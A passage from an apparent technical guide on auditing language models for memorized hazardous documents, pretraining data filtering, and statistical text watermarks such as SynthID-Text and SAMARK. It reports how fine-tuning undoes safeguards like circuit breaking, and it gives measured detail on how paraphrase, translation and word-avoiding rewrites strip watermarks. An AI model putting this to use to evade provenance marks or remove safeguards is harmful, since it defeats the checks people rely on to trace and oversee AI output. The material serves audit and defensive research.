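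Complete rewording would probably remove random strings and most of the marks from STAMP, SPECTRA and the word-pair method, since they depend on particular words. None of the studies that trained real models tested complete rewording. Invented facts should survive better, because a faithful paraphrase keeps them. Cui and colleagues found that models still learned the facts when the documents ranged from news articles to forum posts, although the models needed more documents. A change of file format can also weaken the trace of an unmarked document. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers and tested on text extracted from the PDFs, the effect was about a third as large.

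The evidence on further training is more encouraging but more limited. After Cui and colleagues fine-tuned their marked Olmo model on trivia questions, the loss on the invented facts was still 4.6 standard deviations below average, compared with 5.4 before. They had added the facts during continued pretraining, so this result does not show whether the mark would survive further pretraining on unmarked text. Banaei and colleagues found that unmarked documents added early in the 50-billion-token stage had lost at least 79 percent of their initial effect by the end of that stage. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning preserved 89 percent of the average effect that remained. The manufacturer should also test the original model if it suspects a model that another company has trained further.

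## Detecting memorized hazardous text

A model trained on a dangerous document will not necessarily repeat it to users. Suppose a chemicals regulator keeps a list of 200 restricted documents, including the ostrelline manual, and hires an auditor to test whether a chat model can recite any of them. She can measure this fairly precisely if she has the documents and the model's token probabilities. It is much harder to establish that the model has not learned the information in the documents.

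### Verbatim, near-verbatim and probabilistic memorization

The standard test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and has it choose the most probable token at every step. If the model writes the suffix exactly, it has memorized the passage verbatim. Near-verbatim memorization allows small differences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allows up to five single-token insertions, deletions or replacements.

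Chat models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore replaces the yes-or-no result with the probability of the suffix:

p = P(t₁ | prefix) × P(t₂ | prefix, t₁) × … × P(t₅₀ | prefix, t₁ … t₄₉)

An auditor who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p in one pass, without making the model write the hazardous text. Even if every token had a probability of 90 percent, p would be only about 0.5 percent, so a p of 0.1 percent is high for a passage of this length.

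The yes-or-no test can miss text that a model produces often. Cooper and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*, where an early Llama model with 13 billion weights wrote the exact suffix about once in seven tries. The test missed it because choosing the most likely token at each step produced text slightly different from the book's. The model's chance of writing either the exact suffix or one of two close variants was at least 36 percent.

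A passage has far too many close variants to check them all, and estimating their total probability from random replies can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough to the original. The total may be too low but never too high, and computing it takes about as much computation as 20 samples. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 2, counting close variants this way raised the share of Wikipedia passages classed as memorized from 1.42 to 2.57 percent. In some of their tests, a passage had no chance of appearing verbatim but a more than 85 percent chance of appearing nearly verbatim.

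### Why one clean test means little

If a model produces a passage with probability p on each independent try, the chance that it appears at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a prompt produces the passage with probability p = 0.001, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n = 1,000 independent tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. An auditor who tries the prompt once will miss the passage 99.9 percent of the time. If users send the same prompt 1,000 times a day, the passage will appear on nearly two days out of three.

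| Probability per try | Chance of appearing in 1,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 0.01 | More than 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 29,956 |

The last column also helps interpret a clean result. If the passage does not appear in 3,000 tries, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that its probability per try is below 0.001 for that prompt and those settings.

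### Carrying out an audit

The auditor starts by listing the sensitive documents, including other editions and translations, since the model may have learned one of those instead. The auditor then divides each document into overlapping passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) started a new 100-token passage every 10 characters, because an outsider does not know where the developer's software divided the text.

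Next she searches the training data for each document and counts the copies. An exact search would miss altered copies, which also contribute to memorization. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that put ten copies of a passage into the training data. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC for detecting the original passage only from 0.90 to 0.87. Yet such changes can get copies past a filter for exact repeats.

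If the developer keeps its corpus secret, searching public web data instead may miss the source. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) searched more than 8 trillion tokens of web text for book passages that commercial models had reproduced, and found no exact match for about 61 percent of them. Nearly all the books were in known collections of pirated copies.

The third step is to measure p for every passage. She should test the base model as well as the fine-tuned chat model if the developer allows it, because fine-tuning can hide memorized text without removing it, and further fine-tuning can make the model output it again. If she has only chat access, she has to send prompts repeatedly and count the matches.

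She then needs similar documents that the model never saw, to find out how high p gets without memorization. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from Olmo 2's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after training. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54 percent of the training passages exactly, and the false positive rate, calculated from the later passages, was 1.84 percent. Without this comparison, an auditor would have attributed all 7.54 percent to memorization. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the only match among the later passages was text that the model had in fact seen.

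The two groups still differ in date, which has skewed the results of many membership tests. For the ostrelline manual, the auditor should use recent safety manuals with the same standard phrases as the comparison and remove anything those manuals quote from older documents. Cooper and colleagues had to do this with a new *Hunger Games* novel that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe.

They used that novel to judge how much Llama 3.1 had memorized of an earlier book in the series. For each of four such pairs, they took the highest p in the newer book as the threshold for the older one. The thresholds for the 70-billion-weight model ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, so a passage can count as memorized even if no user will ever see it. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user making a thousand tries per second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the passage.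 By this standard the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries.

The auditor should report both kinds of figure. The share likely to appear within a realistic number of tries reflects the present risk to users, while the larger share includes text that further fine-tuning might make easier to extract. She should treat the larger figure with some caution, because a threshold taken from a single comparison book has no known false positive rate.

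Finally, she records what she did not test, such as other prompts, languages, sampling settings and versions of the model. Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage below the threshold may still be memorized, because a different prompt might lead the model to reproduce it. She can report that no passage exceeded the threshold under the stated conditions, but she should not claim that the model has memorized none of the documents.

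### How much large models memorize

The 2025 study by Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Half were a random sample, and the rest included popular books, obscure ones, and books by authors who had sued Meta. The team counted a passage as memorized if p was at least 0.1 percent and measured how much of each book such passages covered. The table uses stricter cutoffs to compare the very popular *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

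| Model | Book | Covered at p ≥ 1% | Covered at p ≥ 10% | Covered at p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
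| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

An average memorization rate can hide large differences between texts. The larger Llama 3.1 had memorized only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter*. Researchers got it to write out an almost perfect copy of *Harry Potter* starting from the first few words of chapter one. A developer who reports a low average rate has therefore not shown that the model cannot recite a particular hazardous document.

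The team tested the method on four books published after Llama's training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, nothing came close to the 0.1 percent threshold.

Larger models usually memorize more, but size isn't the only factor. The two large Llama models in the table are almost the same size, yet the newer one memorized far more of *Harry Potter*. At the strictest cutoff, the small Pythia model memorized more of *Sandman Slim* than either Llama model.

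The effect of repetition is clearer because researchers have tested it experimentally. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned book passages, biographies and test questions to appear between 0 and 256 times in the training data. Memorization depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger corpus. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

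A model is much less likely to memorize a restricted manual that appears once in trillions of training tokens than a bestseller, but it could memorize a manual that people have reposted hundreds of times. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that removing duplicates from the training data reduced memorization of passages repeated up to about 100 times, but did not help with passages repeated more often, possibly because the filters missed some near-copies.

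Commercial chat models also reproduce long passages. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the longest nearly verbatim block of *Harry Potter* extracted from each of four models: 9,070 words from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 from Grok 3, and 821 from GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced all four, and a model's recall of a famous novel is a poor guide to its recall of an obscure technical document.

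### Knowledge without a memorized passage

A model can produce dangerous information without having memorized any dangerous text. Suppose a public data sheet gives ostrelline's flash point as 24 °C, and a general guide recommends storing such solvents at least 15 degrees below their flash point. A model that has learned both facts can derive the manual's limit of 9 °C without having seen the manual. A model can also assemble a hazardous procedure from steps that appear in ordinary textbooks, and no search for memorized passages will detect this.

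Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from only occasional French phrases in English training documents.

An auditor has to test a model with questions or tasks to find out what it has learned. Identifying the training data responsible requires removing that data and training the model again.

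### Deep Ignorance: removing a subject and retraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for a whole subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents on biology topics related to biological weapons. To avoid working with dangerous material, they measured the models' knowledge with public questions about harmless but related biology. Each training run took about five days on 128 processors.

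They filtered the data in two stages. A language model first extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics, and 6,178 terms remained after checks. The first stage flagged every document containing at least two of these terms. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text processed the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were kept in the data. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

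The strongest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged. It removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage, which used more scientific text. In a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list flagged about 98 percent of the unwanted documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were unwanted.

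Models can often guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, so measuring the lost knowledge took some care. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original questions, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a completion test, which compares the probabilities the model gives to each answer without showing it the options together. Random guessing scores 25 percent on this test too. The last column is an average over four tests of general ability.

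| Filter | Multiple choice | Completion | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Term list only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Term list, with the classifier added in the final stage | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

Filtering lowered the model's score on the completion test to about chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models still did better than chance, perhaps because some questions remain partly guessable. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions improved both a filtered and an unfiltered model by about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

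The experiment gives strong causal evidence about the removed documents as a group, but it does not show which of them mattered. The term list also removed a lot of harmless biology text, which might have supplied part of the knowledge. Adding the classifier kept more of the harmless text and gave similar results, which suggests that most of the knowledge came from the unwanted documents.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed topics, over 10,000 training steps, to see whether the knowledge would come back. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model to scramble its internal processing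 when text concerns a chosen subject.

This resistance has limits. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could almost certainly run more, and that a few thousand extra steps would cost very little. They think collecting good training text would be harder, since the question sets and document collections they used cost more than $200,000 to build.

The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Circuit breaking made this harder, but every safeguard the team tested failed when they both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A chatbot with web search could therefore give a hazardous answer about a subject missing from its training data. In a later online post,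 O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution for models with public weights.

These were small models without chat training, and the test covered one field of factual knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower harmful behaviors.

### Developers' own filtering results

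In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The team used a classifier to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score on a test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Scores on ordinary tests did not fall significantly. The team did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

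The team's choice of classifier also shows why an auditor should ask how a developer tested its filter. A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was the best at telling harmful documents from harmless ones in a test set that versions of the same model had written. But when the team used Sonnet to double-check documents in the real corpus, the filtered model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect the artificial test documents were too unlike real ones.

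A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a page with one hazardous paragraph or discard the useful text around it. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent reduction in computing power was about thirtyfold. Both methods worked better on larger models.

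*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) combined filtering with training steps that make a model worse at medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the resulting one-billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes another approach, which is to train separate groups of artificial neurons on subjects such as virology so that the developer can later remove that knowledge by deleting a group. In models with up to 5 billion weights, deletion worked about as well as filtering. Anthropic has not used the method in its released models, and warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them.

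Developers usually disclose much less about the filters they use in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text, but none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) mentions removing near-duplicates, sexual content and personal data, but defers filters for individual harms to future models. When a developer says it has filtered its corpus, an auditor should ask for the share of documents removed, the filter's error rates on real documents, and test scores for a model trained without the filter.

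## Checking text for a statistical watermark

Suppose the ostrelline paragraph turns up in a text file with no record of which chatbot or person wrote it. If a chatbot wrote it and its developer marks the model's word choices with an output watermark, an investigator with the developer's secret key may be able to identify the model from the words alone.

A detected mark links the text to a model but provides no evidence about the training data. The model would mark the paragraph the same way whether it had learned the storage temperature from the manual, worked it out from a public data sheet, or read it in a document a user pasted in. To connect the model with the manual, the manufacturer would still need a text search, an influence estimate or a membership test.

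### Three ways to mark text

Chat models usually draw each token at random, and watermarking software makes that draw depend on a secret key. It combines the key with the last few tokens, often three, to calculate numbers that look random to anyone without the key. A detector with the key can recalculate these numbers from the text, usually without running the model.

The green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these numbers to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split changes with every token. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. With δ = 2, a 50 percent chance of a green token becomes 88 percent. But if the model assigns a 99 percent probability to a red token, such as the "9" in "9 °C", the chance of a green one rises only from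 1 to 7 percent.

To check a text, the detector counts the green tokens. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, give the score as

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In unmarked text, about γT tokens are green by chance, and z measures how many standard deviations the actual count is above that.

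The green-list method makes some words more common than they would otherwise be. Gumbel-max sampling, which goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, avoids this. As Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *TextSeal*, the software uses the key to calculate a number R between 0 and 1 for every token, and picks the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose "cool" has a probability of 0.6 and an R of 0.5, while "cold" has a probability of 0.4 and an R of 0.7. The values are 0.31 and 0.41, so the software writes "cold". After different preceding words the numbers would be different, and on average each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires.

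The chosen tokens tend to have a high R, so the detector adds up

S = −Σ ln(1 − R)

over the tokens in the text. In unmarked text each term averages 1, so 200 tokens score about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If the model had chosen between two equally likely words every time, each term would average 1.5 and the score would be about 300. If it had been certain of every word, the marked text would score no higher than unmarked text.

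Plain Gumbel-max sampling gives the same reply every time somebody repeats a prompt. TextSeal, Meta's version, avoids this by using two keys and picking one at random for each token.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a tournament, which Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) describe in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can enter more than once. It then uses the key to give each candidate a g-value, which can be as simple as 0 or 1. Candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher g-value advances, or a random one if they tie. Each round uses new g-values, and the winner of the last round becomes the next token.

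In a match between two different words, at least one has a g-value of 1 three times out of four, so winners have more ones than chance would give them. If both candidates are the same word, the match changes nothing. The detector averages the g-values of all the tokens over all m rounds. With values of 0 and 1, the score is

z = (average g − ½) × 2√(mT)

For a single round, this is the same as the green-list score with half the vocabulary green. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that changes the model's word probabilities. Nemecek and colleagues report that developers say they use the version that leaves those probabilities unchanged.

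### From 130 green words to 110

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and, for simplicity, each word is one token. A 200-word text with no mark should contain about 100 green words. If the detector finds 130,

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × ½ × ½) = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24

Only about one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. Suppose somebody then paraphrases the text, and 110 of the 200 words in the new version are green. The score falls to 10 / 7.07 = 1.41, which about 8 percent of unmarked texts would reach, so the investigator can no longer tell from the score whether the text was watermarked.

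The remaining signal would still show up in a longer text. In 1,800 words, 55 percent green is 990 green words against an expected 900, so z = 90 / 21.2 = 4.24 again. The paraphrase cut the excess of green words from 15 percentage points to 5. Since z grows with the square root of the length, reaching the same z with a third of the excess takes nine times as many words.

Length matters even if nobody has edited the text. The disputed ostrelline paragraph might have only 60 words. At the original rate of 65 percent green, its score would be 2.32, which one unmarked text in a hundred would reach. The investigator should test the whole reply if she can get it.

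A partial paraphrase can do this much damage. If the green list for each word depends on the three words before it, a word reliably keeps its color only if all four stay the same. Changing a random quarter of the words leaves 0.75⁴, or 32 percent, of these four-word groups intact, which reduces 130 green words to about 110. A developer could avoid this problem by using the same green list for every word, but outsiders could then work out the list more easily.

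### Predictable text

All three methods depend on the model having a choice of words. Bahri and Wieting contrast the question "Where is Mount Whitney?" with a request for a dreamy haiku about a California trail. The haiku gives the model far more choice, so its watermark is easier to detect.

One test compared watermarked replies from Gemma, a chat model with seven billion weights, with human answers to the same questions. With 100 tokens of text, the Gumbel-max detector classified 90.4 percent of cases correctly. The green-list detector classified 58.0 percent correctly at the weakest setting of δ and 90.2 percent at the strongest. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for the fifth of prompts that left the model the least choice than for the fifth that left it the most.

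Ordinary AI-text detectors, which look for typical features of machine writing, can help with such replies. Binoculars, used alone, scored 93.1 percent, higher than the Gumbel-max detector. Combining a watermark score with a classifier trained on the model's own replies raised accuracy on the most predictable fifth of prompts from 75 to over 95 percent. An investigator can calculate a watermark test's false positive rate in advance, but not the combined test's, because the classifier relies on style. An investigator who needs to defend her result should therefore report the two scores separately.

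### What paraphrasing does

Studies of paraphrasing have reached quite different conclusions. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that detection of paraphrased text recovered once the text reached about 600 tokens. In August 2025, Bahri and Wieting reported that detection was close to random after Gemini 1.5 Pro paraphrased Gemma's replies.

Length probably explains part of the difference, because Bahri and Wieting's main results use 100 tokens. At the 55 percent rate in the example, 100 words would give a z of only 1. Their rewriter was also newer than any model available in 2023, and a better rewriter can change more of the wording without losing the meaning.

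In *SAMARK*, Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested several watermarking methods under the same conditions. They watermarked text from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters and had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite it in three ways: with a plain request, with an instruction to avoid the original words and phrases, and by translating it into another language and back. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts detected at a false positive rate of 1 percent, for prompts from a collection of book summaries.

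| Method | Unchanged | Plain rewrite | Rewrite avoiding original words | Translated and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100.0 | 64.0 | 34.4 | 54.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 99.8 | 38.2 | 17.2 | 29.6 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8 | 23.8 | 10.4 | 12.6 |
| SemStamp (marks sentences) | 96.0 | 49.8 | 39.8 | 58.6 |
| PMark (marks sentences) | 98.0 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 77.0 |
| SAMARK (marks sentences) | 98.0 | 90.5 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

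How often a watermark can be detected after a rewrite depends on the watermarking method, the instruction to the rewriter, and the kind of text. After a plain rewrite, the green list was detectable more than twice as often as SynthID-Text, although it did more harm to the writing in a blind ranking by GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the rewriter for different words roughly halved detection for all three methods that mark individual tokens. On web pages, SynthID-Text survived a plain rewrite 44.1 percent of the time instead of 23.8 percent.

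SAMARK tries to put the mark in the meaning of each sentence, which a faithful paraphrase should preserve. A separate program turns each sentence into a vector, as in embedding search. The secret key defines two directions, and a sentence's vector falls on the positive or negative side of each. For every reply, the software picks a side at random for each direction. The model writes 64 candidates for each sentence, and the software keeps only those on the chosen sides, favoring the ones furthest from the boundary.

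The detector checks whether the sentences in a text fall on the same sides. This check doesn't depend on their order, so a paraphrase that rearranges them has little effect on detection. SemStamp's pattern depends on the preceding sentence and PMark's on the sentence's position, so reordering can disrupt both.

SAMARK's advantage over the green list was smaller in an easier test. On web pages with a plain rewrite, SAMARK detected 78.6 percent and the green list 77.7 percent. When the rewriter had to avoid the original words, the figures were 76.8 and 29.0 percent. The evidence on writing quality is inconsistent. GPT-4.1-mini chose SAMARK's web text over unmarked text in 82 percent of direct comparisons, but ranked it slightly below unmarked text when comparing all the methods together.

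SAMARK also takes a lot of computation, because the model generates about 47 tokens for every token it outputs. Sentences about a single subject may fall on the same sides even without a watermark, so before testing a uniform text such as a safety manual, an investigator should check the false positive rate on similarly uniform text.

No method is likely to prevent watermark removal completely. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves quality. Removal may still be difficult or require a lot of computation.

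### Marked passages in human documents

People often paste a few AI-written paragraphs into a document of their own. Suppose the 200-word text with 130 green words sits in a 2,000-word report, and half of the other 1,800 words are green by chance. The whole report has 1,030 green words, and

z = (1,030 − 1,000) / √(2,000 × ½ × ½) = 1.34

A test of the whole report therefore misses a mark that scores 4.24 on its own.

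One remedy is to test one stretch at a time, but each extra test adds a chance of a false alarm. TextSeal limits the number of tests by using overlapping windows whose lengths double from 50 tokens upwards. A 2,000-word report has about 160 such windows. A simple correction multiplies the lowest window p-value by 160, which gives about 0.002 in this example. TextSeal also tests the whole document and combinations of up to five windows, and corrects for choosing the best of these approaches.

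Sander and colleagues inserted 400 watermarked tokens into unmarked Wikipedia text. Tests of the whole document were no longer significant at the 1 percent level once it exceeded about 4,000 tokens. The window search still gave p-values below 0.0001 at 12,000 tokens, where only 3.3 percent of the text was marked. In an 8,000-token document, the search found the watermark when the 400 tokens were split into two or three pieces, but not when they were split into five pieces of about 80 tokens each. The team generated the marked text with settings that strengthen the watermark and did not reword it.

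Another improvement gives more weight to tokens that had plausible alternatives, which the detector identifies using a second, smaller model. For a typical answer from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, this lowered the p-value from about 1 in 63,000 to 1 in 1.6 million. To check for false alarms, the team ran the detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, and the false positive rate never exceeded the intended rate.

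Watermarks remain difficult to detect in short answers. In a test with another model and five languages, the watermarked answers averaged 150 tokens, and TextSeal detected 63.3 percent of them at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

### Gemini and Claude

Google has used SynthID-Text in its Gemini products since 2024. Google compared users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked text across nearly 20 million live responses and found no difference.

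Anthropic uses its own version of SynthID-Text in Claude models launched on or after August 2, 2026, when an EU requirement to mark AI output took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists many earlier models, going back to Claude Opus 3. The mark applies worldwide, including when customers use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and users cannot turn it off. However, text from six of the older models may lack a reliable mark if a customer has changed the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

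Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) sets out what the mark can and cannot do:

- **Short text:** A small sample contains too few word choices for a reliable result.
- **Facts:** After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so the model has no choice to mark.
- **Code:** Much of it has to be exact, so it contains less of the mark than most prose. Comments in the code leave more room.
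- **Light edits:** These probably won't remove the mark completely.
- **Full rewrites:** Replacing every word removes it.

If Claude only corrects the grammar in a person's text, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detectable. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. An employee could therefore write the ostrelline paragraph in German and have Claude translate it, and the result would be marked even though all of its content came from the employee. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

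A negative result is hard to interpret. The text may come from a person, another company's model, or an older Claude model without the mark, or somebody may have removed the mark by rewriting the text. People can also forge marks, so even a positive result needs supporting evidence.

In August 2026, Anthropic promised a programming interface for checking text, which is now available only as a private preview. Eligible organizations can get access, including regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. The free public tool in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads signed records attached to files and does not check text.

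The ostrelline manufacturer probably could not test the paragraph, because the text is somebody else's. A regulator or an independent researcher could apply to test it. If the text came from Gemini, Anthropic's detector would not help, because it has only Anthropic's key.

### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic's announcement angered users in August 2026. According to Nemecek and colleagues, users complained that the mark would damage code and secretly identify them. Some complaints were that it would be easy to remove, and others were that it would be impossible to remove. Some users canceled their subscriptions. A program advertised as removing the mark received more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Anthropic replied that the mark had no practical effect on quality and carried no identifying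 information.

Nemecek and colleagues sort these claims by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can check Anthropic's statement that it adds no hidden characters, and outside inspection has so far supported it. Testing the watermark's effect on Claude's writing would require marked and unmarked output from the same model, which only Anthropic can supply.

The claims about privacy are the hardest to check. The published version of SynthID-Text puts no information about the user into the text. But if a developer gave every customer a different key, it could trace a text to a customer by finding the matching key. Nobody outside the company could tell whether it was doing this or using one shared key.

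The team could not run a controlled test on Claude or Gemini, so they tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open chat models, Gemma 2 (nine billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion). For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one watermarked reply and two unmarked ones. The second unmarked reply used a different random seed (the starting number for the random choices), which showed how much replies vary without a watermark. They did the same for 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each. A program counted as correct if it passed the problem's tests.

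| Measure | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Preference for marked prose (0.5 means no preference) | 0.501 | 0.515 |
| Correct programs, marked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs, unmarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
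| AUC for full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUC for full-length code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The mark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. Its effect on code was also small. Gemma's programs were about as good with the mark as without it. Llama's success rate fell by 3.1 points, more than chance would explain, and the margin of error extended slightly past the five-point limit the team had set in advance for calling two results equivalent. A language model judged the prose, so the prose result is weaker evidence of what human readers would notice. In Meta's test of TextSeal, human reviewers compared 6,000 pairs of replies, called 79 percent of them ties, and showed no significant preference overall.

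Detection was much less impressive. At the 1 percent false positive rate used in the table, the detector missed about six in ten marked replies at 200 tokens. Huo and colleagues detected 99.8 percent of unedited SynthID-Text passages at the same rate, but they used base models, while Nemecek and colleagues used chat models. Bahri and Wieting note that training a model for chat can leave it with less choice of words. Nemecek and colleagues used the simple average of g-values, although Google's public software includes a trained detector that might do better.

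The detector did barely better than guessing on code. Between 25 and 31 percent of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Most of the rest were short, and fewer than 1 percent of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. At least for this version of the method, the problem was weak detection rather than the damage to code that users had worried about. A developer required to make its output detectable may have little watermark to detect in code.

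These results do not show how well the watermark works in Claude or Gemini, because a company might use different settings or switch the watermark off where the model has few plausible next words. Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements that would let outsiders find out how well it works.

| Requirement | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Release matched outputs with and without the mark, and a detector that reports its score | Independent tests of quality, removal, and human text that a model has edited |
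| Disclose the settings, including any rule for leaving predictable tokens unmarked | A check of how much output really carries the mark, by type of content |
| Allow accredited audits of the keys and the detector | Evidence on whether keys identify customers, published error rates, and a way to dispute a result without relying only on the developer |
| Agree on a shared test procedure, with separate results for each language and type of content | Comparisons between developers, and a check for languages where the mark works poorly |
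| Give every developer's detector a common interface | A way to check text that has passed through several companies' models |

A developer could meet the first two requirements on its own with little extra work, since the software can already generate text without the watermark, and current detectors calculate a score before reducing it to a verdict. The other three need an auditor, an agreed procedure and a body to coordinate the companies. Anthropic's private preview could help meet part of the first requirement, because independent researchers can now apply to test the detector. However, Anthropic gives no error rates on its help page and does not offer unmarked text for comparison.

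## Following a watermark into a model trained on marked text

Suppose a second company's chatbot also writes the ostrelline paragraph. The first developer suspects that the company trained its chatbot on watermarked replies from the developer's own. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. The developer cannot see the company's training data, but it can check whether the student has picked up the watermark.

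A model trained on marked text learns a slight preference for the words that the secret key favors. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues discovered this effect in language models in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) and called it radioactivity, a term from an earlier study of marked images.

### Testing an open model

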